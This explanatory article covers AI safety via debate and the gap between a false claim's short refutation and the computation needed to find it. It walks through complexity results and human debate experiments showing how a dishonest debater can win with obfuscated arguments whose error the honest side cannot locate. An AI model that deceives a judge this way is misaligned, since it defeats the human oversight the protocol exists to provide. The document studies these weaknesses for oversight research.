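# When a false claim has a short refutation that an honest AI debater cannot find

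## What is a short refutation, and what does AI debate assume about it?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, usually a human, who understands the question less well than they do, and training rewards the system that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a false answer would have a flaw, that the opposing system would find it, and that even a weak judge would recognise it once that system pointed it out.

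Finding the weak point is the part that can fail. A program a million lines long may contain one bug that any engineer would recognise on sight, and a system that has to locate the bug may still run out of computing time first. (In this literature an "honest" debater is simply one that argues for the true answer, and a "lie" is a false statement. Neither word implies anything about what goes on inside the system.)

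### How a debate runs

Both systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then the judge decides which system wins and which loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows only one line through a large tree of possible points and counterpoints, but the judge treats that line as evidence about the whole tree because strong opponents chose it. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional Go player's moves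 can still count the score at the end.

The systems learn by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and training reinforces whatever wins. To reduce the number of human verdicts needed, another model can learn to predict them and judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can answer without debating. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, pointed out in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. Researchers have since trained language models by self-play to win debates, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

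### Why honesty is supposed to win

Laid out as premises, the 2018 argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training pushes each debater toward winning and leaves it free to choose which answer to defend.
2. One exposed flaw in a debater's case is enough to lose the debate.
3. The debaters can narrow a disagreement down to a statement small enough for the judge to settle.
4. The judge settles such statements correctly.
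5. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

If all of this holds, a false answer loses to a good opponent, and training should favour true answers.

The rules of the game establish the incentive and the one-flaw standard. Human competitive debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues deliberately drop that convention, because a debate can stay short only if the players may ignore everything except the most contentious point. To narrow the debate to that point, they describe a method in which a debater states what holds halfway through a long chain of reasoning, the opponent says which half contains the mistake, and the two repeat this on the chosen half. Whether human judges are good enough is an open empirical question, and Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

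Irving and colleagues call the claim about lying their central claim, and they treat its truth in any particular setting as something to test. If it is true, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth convincingly in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own). In that case they also hope that self-play will come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Amodei and Irving conceded in OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that no theory guarantees that self-play will reach optimal play.

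"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage when both debaters know more than the judge. It is weak evidence that an honest debater can find a refutation that is hard to find, because the debaters saw the whole image and ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, so a good reply, where one existed, was probably easy to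 find.

In another example from the 2018 paper, two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, and Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. A judge who has never studied the field can assess the dispute from there, since Alice can't switch to a different location when Bob defends the lemma. The argument therefore depends heavily on Alice being able to find the mistake.

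### Length, checking and search

A short refutation, also called a witness of falsity, is a piece of evidence that a limited judge can check, that is short relative to the claim, and that shows the claim is false. For example, the number 83 refutes the claim "8051 is prime" because 8051 divided by 83 is exactly 97. The judge can check this without knowing any theory of prime numbers or trusting whoever supplied the 83.

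Now let N be a number of 2,048 bits, which is 617 decimal digits, and let N be the product of two large primes. The claim "N is prime" is false in the same way, and a factor refutes it in the same way. Three quantities that looked alike for 8051 now come apart:

- The length of the refutation stays small. The smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of N, so it has at most 309 digits.
- The cost of checking it stays small too. One division settles the matter, and a computer does it in a tiny fraction of a second.
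- The search cost, meaning the computation needed to find the factor, is enormous. Trying every candidate up to the square root could take around 2^1024 divisions, and although cleverer methods exist, no publicly known method for ordinary computers makes the search practical at this size.

A refutation can be short and easy to check but still hard to find. The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie sounds convincing because it is easy to read as a claim about length and checking. A lie has to fit with everything around it, while a refutation only has to show one error. Irving and colleagues require the debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and self-play between copies of one model makes them equal. Equal strength does not solve the problem of finding the refutation, though. Alice can falsely claim that N is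 prime without computing anything, and being exactly as powerful as Alice does not enable Bob to find a factor.

### Refuting a claim and refuting an argument

Bob can also refute "N is prime" without finding N's factors. If N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For almost every composite number, the remainder is not 1, and computing it for a 2,048-bit number takes only about 2,000 squarings, each followed by a division. So Bob can quickly show that N is composite with a test of this kind, even though he cannot find the refutation that gives its factors, as long as the judge accepts the theorem behind the test.

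This refutes the *claim*: it shows that "N is prime" is false. Refuting an *argument* means showing that a particular piece of support for a claim fails. A person who says that 97 is prime because all odd numbers are prime has given a bad argument, which the number 9 refutes, and 97 is prime all the same. The gap opens in the other direction as well, and that direction causes the trouble for debate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments with human debaters, give an example built on RSA-2048, a well-known number of exactly the kind described above. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues in two steps:

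1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The argument concludes that the number has no prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can easily refute this conclusion with a primality test, so it knows that at least one step is false, but the test doesn't show which one. Finding the false step is about as hard as factoring the number, because a debater that could reliably tell whether a factor lies below X, for any X, could find the smaller factor by repeated halving in about 1,024 rounds.

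In a debate that proceeds by narrowing, the honest side has to say where the argument goes wrong. Bob can use his knowledge that the conclusion is false to make a counter-argument, but Alice can answer that his proof of the primality test contains an error that *she* cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a real judge, who could see that a mistake in a short proof about primality is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They use it as a simple illustration of what they call an obfuscated argument. More generally, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve a computationally intractable problem in order to win.

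### The vocabulary of complexity theory

The formal results replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time |
| NP | Questions for which every true "yes" has a witness of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, such as "Is N composite?" |
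| coNP | Questions for which every true "no" has such a witness, so that every false "yes" has a short refutation, such as "Is N prime?" |
| MA | Like NP, except that the checking algorithm may use random numbers and may err with probability below one third |
| PSPACE | Questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs |
| Oracle | A black box that answers one query in one step |
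| Completeness | If the claim is true, the debater arguing for it can win whatever the opponent does |
| Soundness | If the claim is false, the debater arguing for it cannot win against a suitable honest opponent |

The definitions of NP and coNP require a witness that can be checked quickly, but they don't limit how long it takes to find one. "Is N prime?" is also in P, so an algorithm can always detect a false "yes" quickly, but the algorithm need not find a factor when it does.

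In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the oracle stands for human judgement. A debater's query to the oracle represents the model predicting what a person would answer, while a judge's query represents asking an actual person, so only the judge's queries take human time. Completeness requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability above one half, and soundness requires the judge to accept a false claim with probability below one half. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these probabilities.

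### What unlimited debaters can settle

Irving and colleagues prove which questions debate can answer in theory. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If one system may give the judge a witness, the judge can answer those in NP. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, Alice wins when *there exists* a statement such that *for every* reply the judge still sides with her, and this takes debate one level beyond NP. Every further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". When the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the alternating Turing machines of Chandra and colleagues (1981) are an earlier, related idea.

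The phrase "there exists" introduces the assumption of unlimited computing power. It covers every possible reply, and optimal play means that a debater produces the right reply whenever there is one, so by definition any right reply that exists can be found. Irving and colleagues explicitly allow the debaters arbitrary computational power, call the complexity results "analogies only", and list more realistic models as future work.

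Their example of counting primes shows how much computation it can take to find a short refutation. Alice states how many primes there are among all numbers of up to n bits, and she can make this number up. She then states the count for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too. Bob says which one, and they split that half again. After about n rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 200, the judge has to do some 200 additions and one primality test. But Bob has to know at every split which count is wrong, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200 that is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years.

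Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote in 2023 that the original framework in general assumes an honest strategy that can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Barnes called unbounded debaters "a totally unreasonable assumption" in the interview with Filan. She and Christiano had never expected unlimited systems, but they had hoped that trained models would compactly represent problems that look exponentially large to a human, and that debate could unpack the relevant parts for the judge. By 2020 they considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in MA, meaning those that someone with the debaters' computing resources could verify from a written proof.

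### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the contrast between checking and search by showing how little the judge must check. For an input of n bits, the judge can reach the right verdict by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, drawn from the input and the transcript (the complete written record of the debate). This suffices for everything that polynomial-time judges can decide through debate. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra advice for each input length.

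The proof uses cross-examination. After the original debate, Alice writes down the judge's computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, with the value at every gate. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, then the three values involved, and checks one step of logic. For a circuit of m gates, this takes log₂ m + 3 queries. The judge cannot use many fewer. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries, because with fewer, some positions would not be read in any possible course of the inspection.

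For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries. This matches its lower bound, which is the base-2 logarithm of a million. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit and is about 43 queries for a circuit of a trillion gates, which is still very little reading.

None of this limits what the debaters compute, and the 2026 paper models them as "all-powerful". Pointing to the wrong gate is the easy part of Bob's job, since he can check a written-out circuit gate by gate, with computation proportional to its size. But for a hard PSPACE problem, that circuit covers only the judge's final decision. The original debate comes first, and Bob may need exponential computation to choose the right replies in it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list bounded debaters among their open problems and ask whether the logarithmic count still holds when the debaters,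 too, have limited computation.

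## Why can a short refutation exist and still be infeasible to find?

A debater with unlimited computation can find any short refutation by trying every candidate. A bounded debater can't try them all, though it may still know, for example, that the claim is false or that a refutation of some modest length must exist. The four false claims below all have short refutations, but they differ in how much anyone can know about the refutation before finding it.

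### A number that is not prime

The remainder test described earlier shows that 8051 is composite, because dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves 2274 instead of 1, but this remainder does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97.

A few composite numbers pass this test. For example, 341 is 11 times 31, yet dividing 2^340 by 341 leaves 1. The Miller-Rabin test, the standard fix, also checks the remainders of smaller powers on the way to 2^340. It starts with 2^85, which leaves 32 on division by 341, and squares it twice, because 340 is 4 times 85. The first squaring gives 32^2 = 1024, which leaves 1. If N is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and N − 1. Since 32 is neither, 341 is composite. For every odd composite N, at least three quarters of the possible bases (the numbers used in place of 2) show that N is composite in one of these ways, so the probability that twenty random bases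 all fail to show it is below one in a trillion.

The test happens to reveal a factor of 341, because 341 divides 32² − 1 = 31 × 33, and 31 is one of its prime factors. But a product of two large random primes almost always fails the plain remainder test for a random base, leaving a remainder that, like 2274, doesn't reveal a factor. The base is then a second short refutation of the same claim, and a laptop can find it in milliseconds.

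The tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored on 1 December 2026. The largest number factored so far from the same family of challenge numbers is RSA-896, which has 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic factored it in September with the help of Claude, the company's language model, and idle graphics processors (GPUs). That took about 30 GPU-years. The smaller RSA-260, which has 862 bits, had taken about 4,900 GPU-days at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). AI agents helped write and tune the GPU code, but the algorithm, the general number field sieve, was already known.

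The tracker estimates that the sieve needs very roughly 2^117 operations to factor a 2,048-bit number, far fewer than the 2^1024 that trial division could need. Even so, extrapolating from RSA-896 suggests that this takes around 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years. The tracker presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that leaves out memory and other bottlenecks.

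Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard. In November 2026 a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces part of the rumour to a blog comment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later struck out, and notes that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) explains that the factoring results Google Research published on 25 November concern subexponential algorithms, which are faster than exponential algorithms but slower than polynomial ones. It adds that even a polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow in practice to break real keys. The factors of RSA-2048 are therefore infeasible to find with publicly known methods, but a new method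 could change that.

### Two strings with the same hash

SHA-256 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of almost any length into a string of 256 bits. The claim that no two inputs have the same SHA-256 value is false, because there are 2^257 different strings of 257 bits but only 2^256 possible values, so at least two of those strings must share a value. Two such strings, called a collision, refute the claim. Each fits into 33 bytes, and the judge checks the refutation by running SHA-256 twice.

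The obvious way to find a collision is to hash one string after another until two hashes match. After k strings there are about k²/2 pairs, and each has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely when k gets near 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine computing a billion billion hashes a second would need around ten trillion years to do that many.

This is the number of steps for generic search, which ignores how the function works inside. A weakness in the design can reduce that number. SHA-1, an older function, has 160-bit values, so generic search would take about 2^80 steps. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision that took roughly 2^63 steps to find. SHA-256 has resisted attack much better. By 2024 cryptographers had produced an actual collision for a version cut down from 64 internal steps to 31, but nobody has published one for the full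 function.

The counting argument doesn't help a debater find a collision, because it applies to every function with 256-bit values and so contains no information about where SHA-256's collisions lie. A debater can be certain that a refutation exists without ever running SHA-256, whereas learning that "N is prime" was false required computing something about N.

### A short proof

A refutation can also be an argument in several steps. Take the formula

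(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (not-y)

and the claim that some choice of true and false for x and y makes it true. Each bracket is a clause. Resolution, a simple proof system, has essentially one rule: if one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, combine everything else in the two clauses into a new clause. From (x or y) and (not-x or y) it gives (y). From (y) and (not-y) it gives the empty clause, which no choice can make true. So the claim is false, and a judge can check the refutation line by line. Resolution matters in practice because most modern programs that solve such formulas build on it.

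Some formulas have only extremely long Resolution refutations, which no algorithm could write down quickly. Finding a refutation may also be infeasible when a short one exists. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest refutation. That is enough time to write out the shortest refutation, or one polynomially longer, so the difficulty is in the search.

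Their proof translates any formula F whose clauses have at most three parts into a new formula G of size r. If some assignment of true and false satisfies F, then G has a refutation whose length is polynomial in r, with an exponent as close to 1 as one likes. If no assignment satisfies F, every refutation of G has more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines, where d can be close to 2. If a fast refutation-finder existed, one could find out whether F is satisfiable by running it on G for a polynomial amount of time and checking whether it produced a refutation. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

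G roughly encodes the statement "F has a Resolution refutation of length s", in a version that Atserias and Müller made harder so that their proof would work. If an assignment satisfies F, this statement is false, and the assignment shows how to refute it. Every line of the supposed refutation of F would have to contain a literal that is true under the assignment. Following these true literals from line to line leads to a contradiction at the empty clause, which has no literals. Someone who knows the assignment can therefore write down the short refutation of G directly. Without the assignment, finding any refutation of comparable length is, in the worst case, as hard as satisfiability.

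The evidence for hardness is better here than for factoring or SHA-256 because it rests on P ≠ NP, which most complexity theorists believe, rather than on failed attempts to attack one particular function. Atserias and Müller also rule out subexponential search, unless every problem in NP has a subexponential algorithm. For some stronger proof systems, the evidence again depends on cryptographic assumptions. They recount that Krajíček and Pudlák showed earlier that nobody can automate proof search in one such system, Extended Frege, if RSA is secure.

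### Euler's sum of powers

In all three cases so far, somebody could know that the claim was false before having the refutation in question. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that for any n above 2 it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. Four fifth powers, for example, should never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published the following:

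27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which a person can confirm with pencil and paper. But for almost two centuries there was no counterpart to the Miller-Rabin test or the counting argument that could show the conjecture was false without finding a counterexample. A mathematician who had tried all numbers up to 100 would have found no counterexample and reasonably become slightly more confident in a false claim.

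The search is small by modern standards. There are about 18 million ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 143, allowing repeats. Lander and Parkin used a CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the time, but a laptop can now check them all in seconds. Euler would have needed about a century, testing one combination a minute for eight hours a day.

With fourth powers, brute force does much worse. Noam Elkies published a counterexample in 1988:

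2,682,440^4 + 15,365,639^4 + 18,796,760^4 = 20,615,673^4

Trying every combination of three numbers up to that size would take about 10^21 trials. Elkies used the theory of elliptic curves to narrow down where to look. How long a search takes therefore depends on the method as well as the machine, and "infeasible to find" always means infeasible with certain methods and resources.

### Search and decision

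Complexity theorists separate two tasks here. A decision problem asks whether a witness exists, and a search problem asks for the witness itself.

For satisfiability, a debater that can decide can also search. Suppose a debater has to refute the claim that no assignment satisfies this formula:

(x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-x or not-z) and (not-y or z)

A satisfying assignment would be a short refutation. Suppose also that the debater has an oracle that only ever answers "satisfiable" or "not satisfiable". It can then proceed like this:

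1. It asks about the whole formula. The answer is yes, so a satisfying assignment exists.
2. It sets x to true and asks about what remains. The second clause now requires z and the third requires not-z, so the answer is no. Since some assignment works, x must be false.
3. With x false, it sets y to true and asks again. Only z remains, and the answer is yes.
4. It sets z to true. The answer is yes.

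The assignment is x false, y true, z true. The method takes n + 1 questions for n variables, so a hundred variables take 101 questions, although there are about 10^30 possible assignments. Anyone who can decide satisfiability quickly can therefore also find satisfying assignments quickly. This is called a search-to-decision reduction, and every NP-complete problem has one.

The method depends on which questions can be asked. Answers to "Does N have a factor below X?" would be enough to find factors by repeated halving, as in Barnes and Christiano's example. It doesn't help to ask "Is N composite?", since anyone can already answer that quickly.

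It also takes time, because each question depends on the answer to the one before, so a debater can't ask them all at once. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985), in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, observed that search and decision are equivalent for ordinary step-by-step computation in polynomial time, but that the answer is much less clear for fast parallel computation. Even writing out n questions about a formula with n variables takes about n² steps. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar showed that a search-to-decision reduction for satisfiability in quasi-linear time (barely more than the time needed to read the formula) would put all of NP into quasi-polynomial time, which they consider unlikely. So a debater whose running time is limited to a small multiple of the formula's length may be able to decide whether a refutation exists but be unable to find it.

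### When deciding is not enough

Outside the NP-complete problems, the reduction can fail even when it is allowed polynomial time. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) proved in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* that some problem in NP has no search-to-decision reduction if EE ≠ NEE. EE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in double-exponential time (within 2^(c·2^n) steps for an input of length n and some constant c). NEE contains those where every true "yes" has a witness that an algorithm can check within such a time. The assumption is the double-exponential analogue of P ≠ NP. It implies P ≠ NP, but Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

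The argument turns on sparse sets, which have very few members. In outline:

1. Take a question that is in NEE and not in EE, and pad its inputs with so much filler that double-exponential time in the original length becomes polynomial time in the padded length. The padded problem is in NP.
2. Valid padded inputs are extremely rare. Among all the strings that a polynomial-time algorithm could put to an oracle, only about log N are in any doubt, where N is the padded length.
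3. Suppose a search-to-decision reduction existed. One could run it without an oracle by trying every combination of yes and no for those few strings. There are only polynomially many combinations, and one can check any witness that comes out.
4. This would solve the padded problem in polynomial time and the original question in double-exponential time, which contradicts the assumption.

The result is stronger than it may look, because it covers every possible format for the witness. In the problem Bellare and Goldwasser constructed, no format makes a witness easy to find. "Is N composite?" is not such a problem, because a factor seems hard to find but a base for which N fails the Miller-Rabin test is easy to find. Earlier results concerned particular formats. For example, Leslie Valiant described a format in which every input has a witness, so deciding is trivial, but finding a witness still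 takes more than polynomial time under a plausible assumption. The SHA-256 claim is similar to Valiant's example.

Bellare and Goldwasser studied how powerful a prover must be to convince a judge of an answer. At a minimum, it must be able to work out the answer itself. They call a proof system "competitive" if this ability is also enough, meaning that the honest prover needs only polynomial time when given an oracle for the yes-or-no question. If the prover's proof is simply a witness, the system is competitive exactly when search reduces to decision. So if the assumption holds, there are questions that an honest prover can answer correctly without being able to show the judge that its answer is right.

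A conversation between prover and judge sometimes helps. A number x is a square modulo N if x and y² leave the same remainder when divided by N, for some integer y. A prover that can tell squares from non-squares can convince a judge that x is *not* a square. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose between sending a random square and sending x times a random square, and the prover says which it was. If x is a non-square, the prover can tell them apart. If x is a square, the two kinds of message look the same, so a cheating prover has to guess and passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k.

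If the false claim is instead that x is not a square, the number y is a short refutation. Bellare and Goldwasser give an interactive proof for this case that works when N has a fixed number of prime factors. For general N, every interactive proof they knew of required the prover to be able to factor N, and the ability to tell squares from non-squares is not known to be enough for that. They also proved, under a somewhat stronger assumption that allows for randomised algorithms, that some problem in NP has no competitive interactive proof, so randomness and interaction cannot always make up for a missing witness.

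The theorems concern a prover working alone, so they do not show what happens in debate, where a prover can exploit an opponent's statements. They do rule out one easy argument for debate, that a system able to recognise a false claim must also be able to produce evidence against it.

### One question, one program

Everything so far has concerned problems with infinitely many instances. For a single question, "able to find" is surprisingly difficult to define. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discusses this difficulty for hash functions. Two short strings with the same SHA-256 value exist, so there is a short program that contains both strings and prints them almost instantly. Similarly, there is a program that prints the smaller factor of RSA-2048. Nobody knows how to write either program, but both exist regardless of what people know.

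The claim "no efficient algorithm outputs a SHA-256 collision" is therefore false if taken literally. Cryptographers mean that nobody knows such an algorithm, and Rogaway remarks that a statement of this kind seems to lie "outside the realm of mathematics". He used SHA-1 as his example, ten years before a collision was published. The program that prints that collision was as short and fast in 2007 as it is today, but nobody knew it then.

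The traditional way round the problem is to define difficulty over a family of functions, each selected by a public key. Someone picks a key at random, and the attacker succeeds if it outputs a collision for that key. A program can easily contain a collision for one key, but it can't contain a separate one for each of 2^160 keys, so it has to search. Rogaway finds this mathematically sound but a poor description of reality, since the US standards agency NIST published SHA-1 as one fixed function and never indicated that it had drawn the function at random from a family.

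Rogaway proposes stating results as explicit reductions instead. Take a signature scheme that first hashes a message and then signs the hash. The usual theorem would be that if an algorithm for forging signatures exists, then an algorithm for finding collisions exists. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, since the collision-finding algorithm exists anyway. Rogaway's version gives a recipe for turning any forging algorithm into one that either finds collisions or breaks the underlying signature scheme, using about the same amount of computation. Anyone who knows how to forge signatures therefore also knows how to do one of these things. The theorem needs no statement about what humanity currently knows.

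If a false claim has a short refutation, it is trivially true that an honest debater can refute it, because some debater has the refutation built in. It is more informative to assert that a single debater, fixed in advance, can refute every false claim in a family in time polynomial in the claim's length. The assertion can also be made relative to an opponent, in which case a known recipe turns any dishonest debater into an honest one that beats it using at most a specified multiple of the opponent's computation. Irving and colleagues' requirement that the debaters be about equally strong suggests this relative version, but it doesn't specify what the honest debater can do with its share of the computation.

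The distinction matters in practice for language models because their training text contains many known refutations. A model that answers Euler's conjecture with the counterexample 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144 has very likely reproduced it from that text, so the answer is poor evidence of the model's ability to search.

### Worst case and average case

P ≠ NP is a worst-case assumption. It implies that every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas might be so rare that nobody ever comes across one. The theorems of Atserias and Müller and of Bellare and Goldwasser inherit this limitation, so they establish that hard cases exist but not that they are common.

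Average-case hardness is relative to a probability distribution over the cases, and the same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. About 88 out of 100 randomly chosen large integers have a prime factor below 100, so refuting "N is prime" with a factor is usually very easy. But if N is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, known methods practically never find a factor. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because a system whose keys are rarely hard to break protects almost nobody. Rogaway's keyed definition is also average-case, since it measures the attacker's chance of success over a random key.

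Which notion matters for debate depends on who picks the cases, and the opponent has a lot of influence over that choice. The opponent can look for claims that are hard to refute, so it isn't enough for refutations to be easy to find on typical questions. But a bounded opponent can only use hard cases that it can produce. Goldreich (2003) describes work with Ben-David, Chor and Luby that extended the theory of average-case complexity, begun by Leonid Levin, to distributions that an efficient algorithm can sample from. This fits debate quite well, because one can think of a dishonest debater as such an algorithm.

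For Resolution, a dishonest debater would need a supply of satisfiable formulas F whose satisfying assignments are hard to find. P ≠ NP guarantees that hard formulas exist but doesn't provide a method for generating them. Hard cases are easy to generate with factoring. A computer can generate two large random primes and multiply them in well under a minute. The debater can then falsely claim that the product is prime, and no publicly known method can feasibly recover its factors. A primality test still refutes that claim, but it doesn't help settle a dispute about where the factors lie.

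## What happens in a debate when both sides know an error exists but neither can locate it?

The difficulty seen in artificial disputes about where a number's factors lie also occurs with ordinary subjects. Barnes and Christiano ran into it when people debated melting ice and water squirting out of pipes. They were on an OpenAI team that tested debate from the second half of 2019 through 2020, with human players standing in for AI systems.

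### The players and the questions

*Writeup*, a progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their work in late 2019, explains why they used people. A physicist paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones. An AI system that knows more physics than its judges would have the same incentive. Rules that get good answers out of human experts might work for AI systems too, and if no rules work for human experts, the prospects for AI systems look poor.

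Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The debaters knew a fair amount of physics, but the judges did not. The team recruited judges online, accepting only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

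The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. A small but statistically significant improvement over guessing would not have been enough, because they were looking for rules that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people to play the dishonest side in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wanted good physicists who were also very good at argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. She also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

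### The rules

In the first debates, which were free exchanges of text, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the right answer.

The team then divided the debate into rounds. In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, each debater supports its position in a round with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters, and may object to the other side's claims. An objection that the other side contests can become the subject of the next round. The dispute narrows to one small claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

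Barnes explained to Filan that a judge choosing which dispute to pursue would only be guessing, whereas the debaters know which of them has made a mistake. A later rule therefore let a debater give up a small part of its score to make the choice. The debater gets that part back at the end if it was getting closer to a real mistake, but loses it if it kept questioning a sound argument.

Another rule, cross-examination, dealt with ambiguity. In the ice debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it, and a dishonest debater could switch between the two whenever that helped. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy can't tailor its answer to the later debate because it hasn't seen it. Nobody can save a copy of a human, so the team devised substitutes, such as replaying part of the debate after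 an unexpected answer. For debaters with unlimited computation, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which every true "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

These rules work only if the honest debater knows where to dig.

### An argument that neither side could fault

One debate was about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't point to the flaw.

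She could still have relied on the perpetual motion argument, which is simple and persuasive. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which the team wanted to avoid because they expected judges to do better with very small claims when they don't understand the subject.

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had concluded that this was a general problem. Debaters could often produce arguments of this kind, and such arguments seemed to exist for all the physics questions the two had been studying. Optimal play was already known to be computationally intractable in some cases. The new observation was that a dishonest human could create such a case in an ordinary-language debate, in a way that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play.

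The evidence for this is fairly thin. It consists of worked examples, and Barnes told Filan a few months later that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. The team had come up with a number of these arguments and judged from them that a practised debater could get good at making them. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

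### What makes an argument obfuscated

An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose error neither debater can locate, although both know that there is one. Barnes and Christiano define it together with the honest argument that it resembles:

| | Obfuscated dishonest argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
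| Wrong steps | A small number, enough to make the argument invalid | None, but a relatively small number would make the argument invalid |
| Size | So large that a simple search is unlikely to reach a wrong step | So large that a random search could not feasibly find a wrong step if there were one |
| What the opponent can say | Any given step has a small chance of being wrong | Enough steps are wrong to sink the argument, but nobody can say which |

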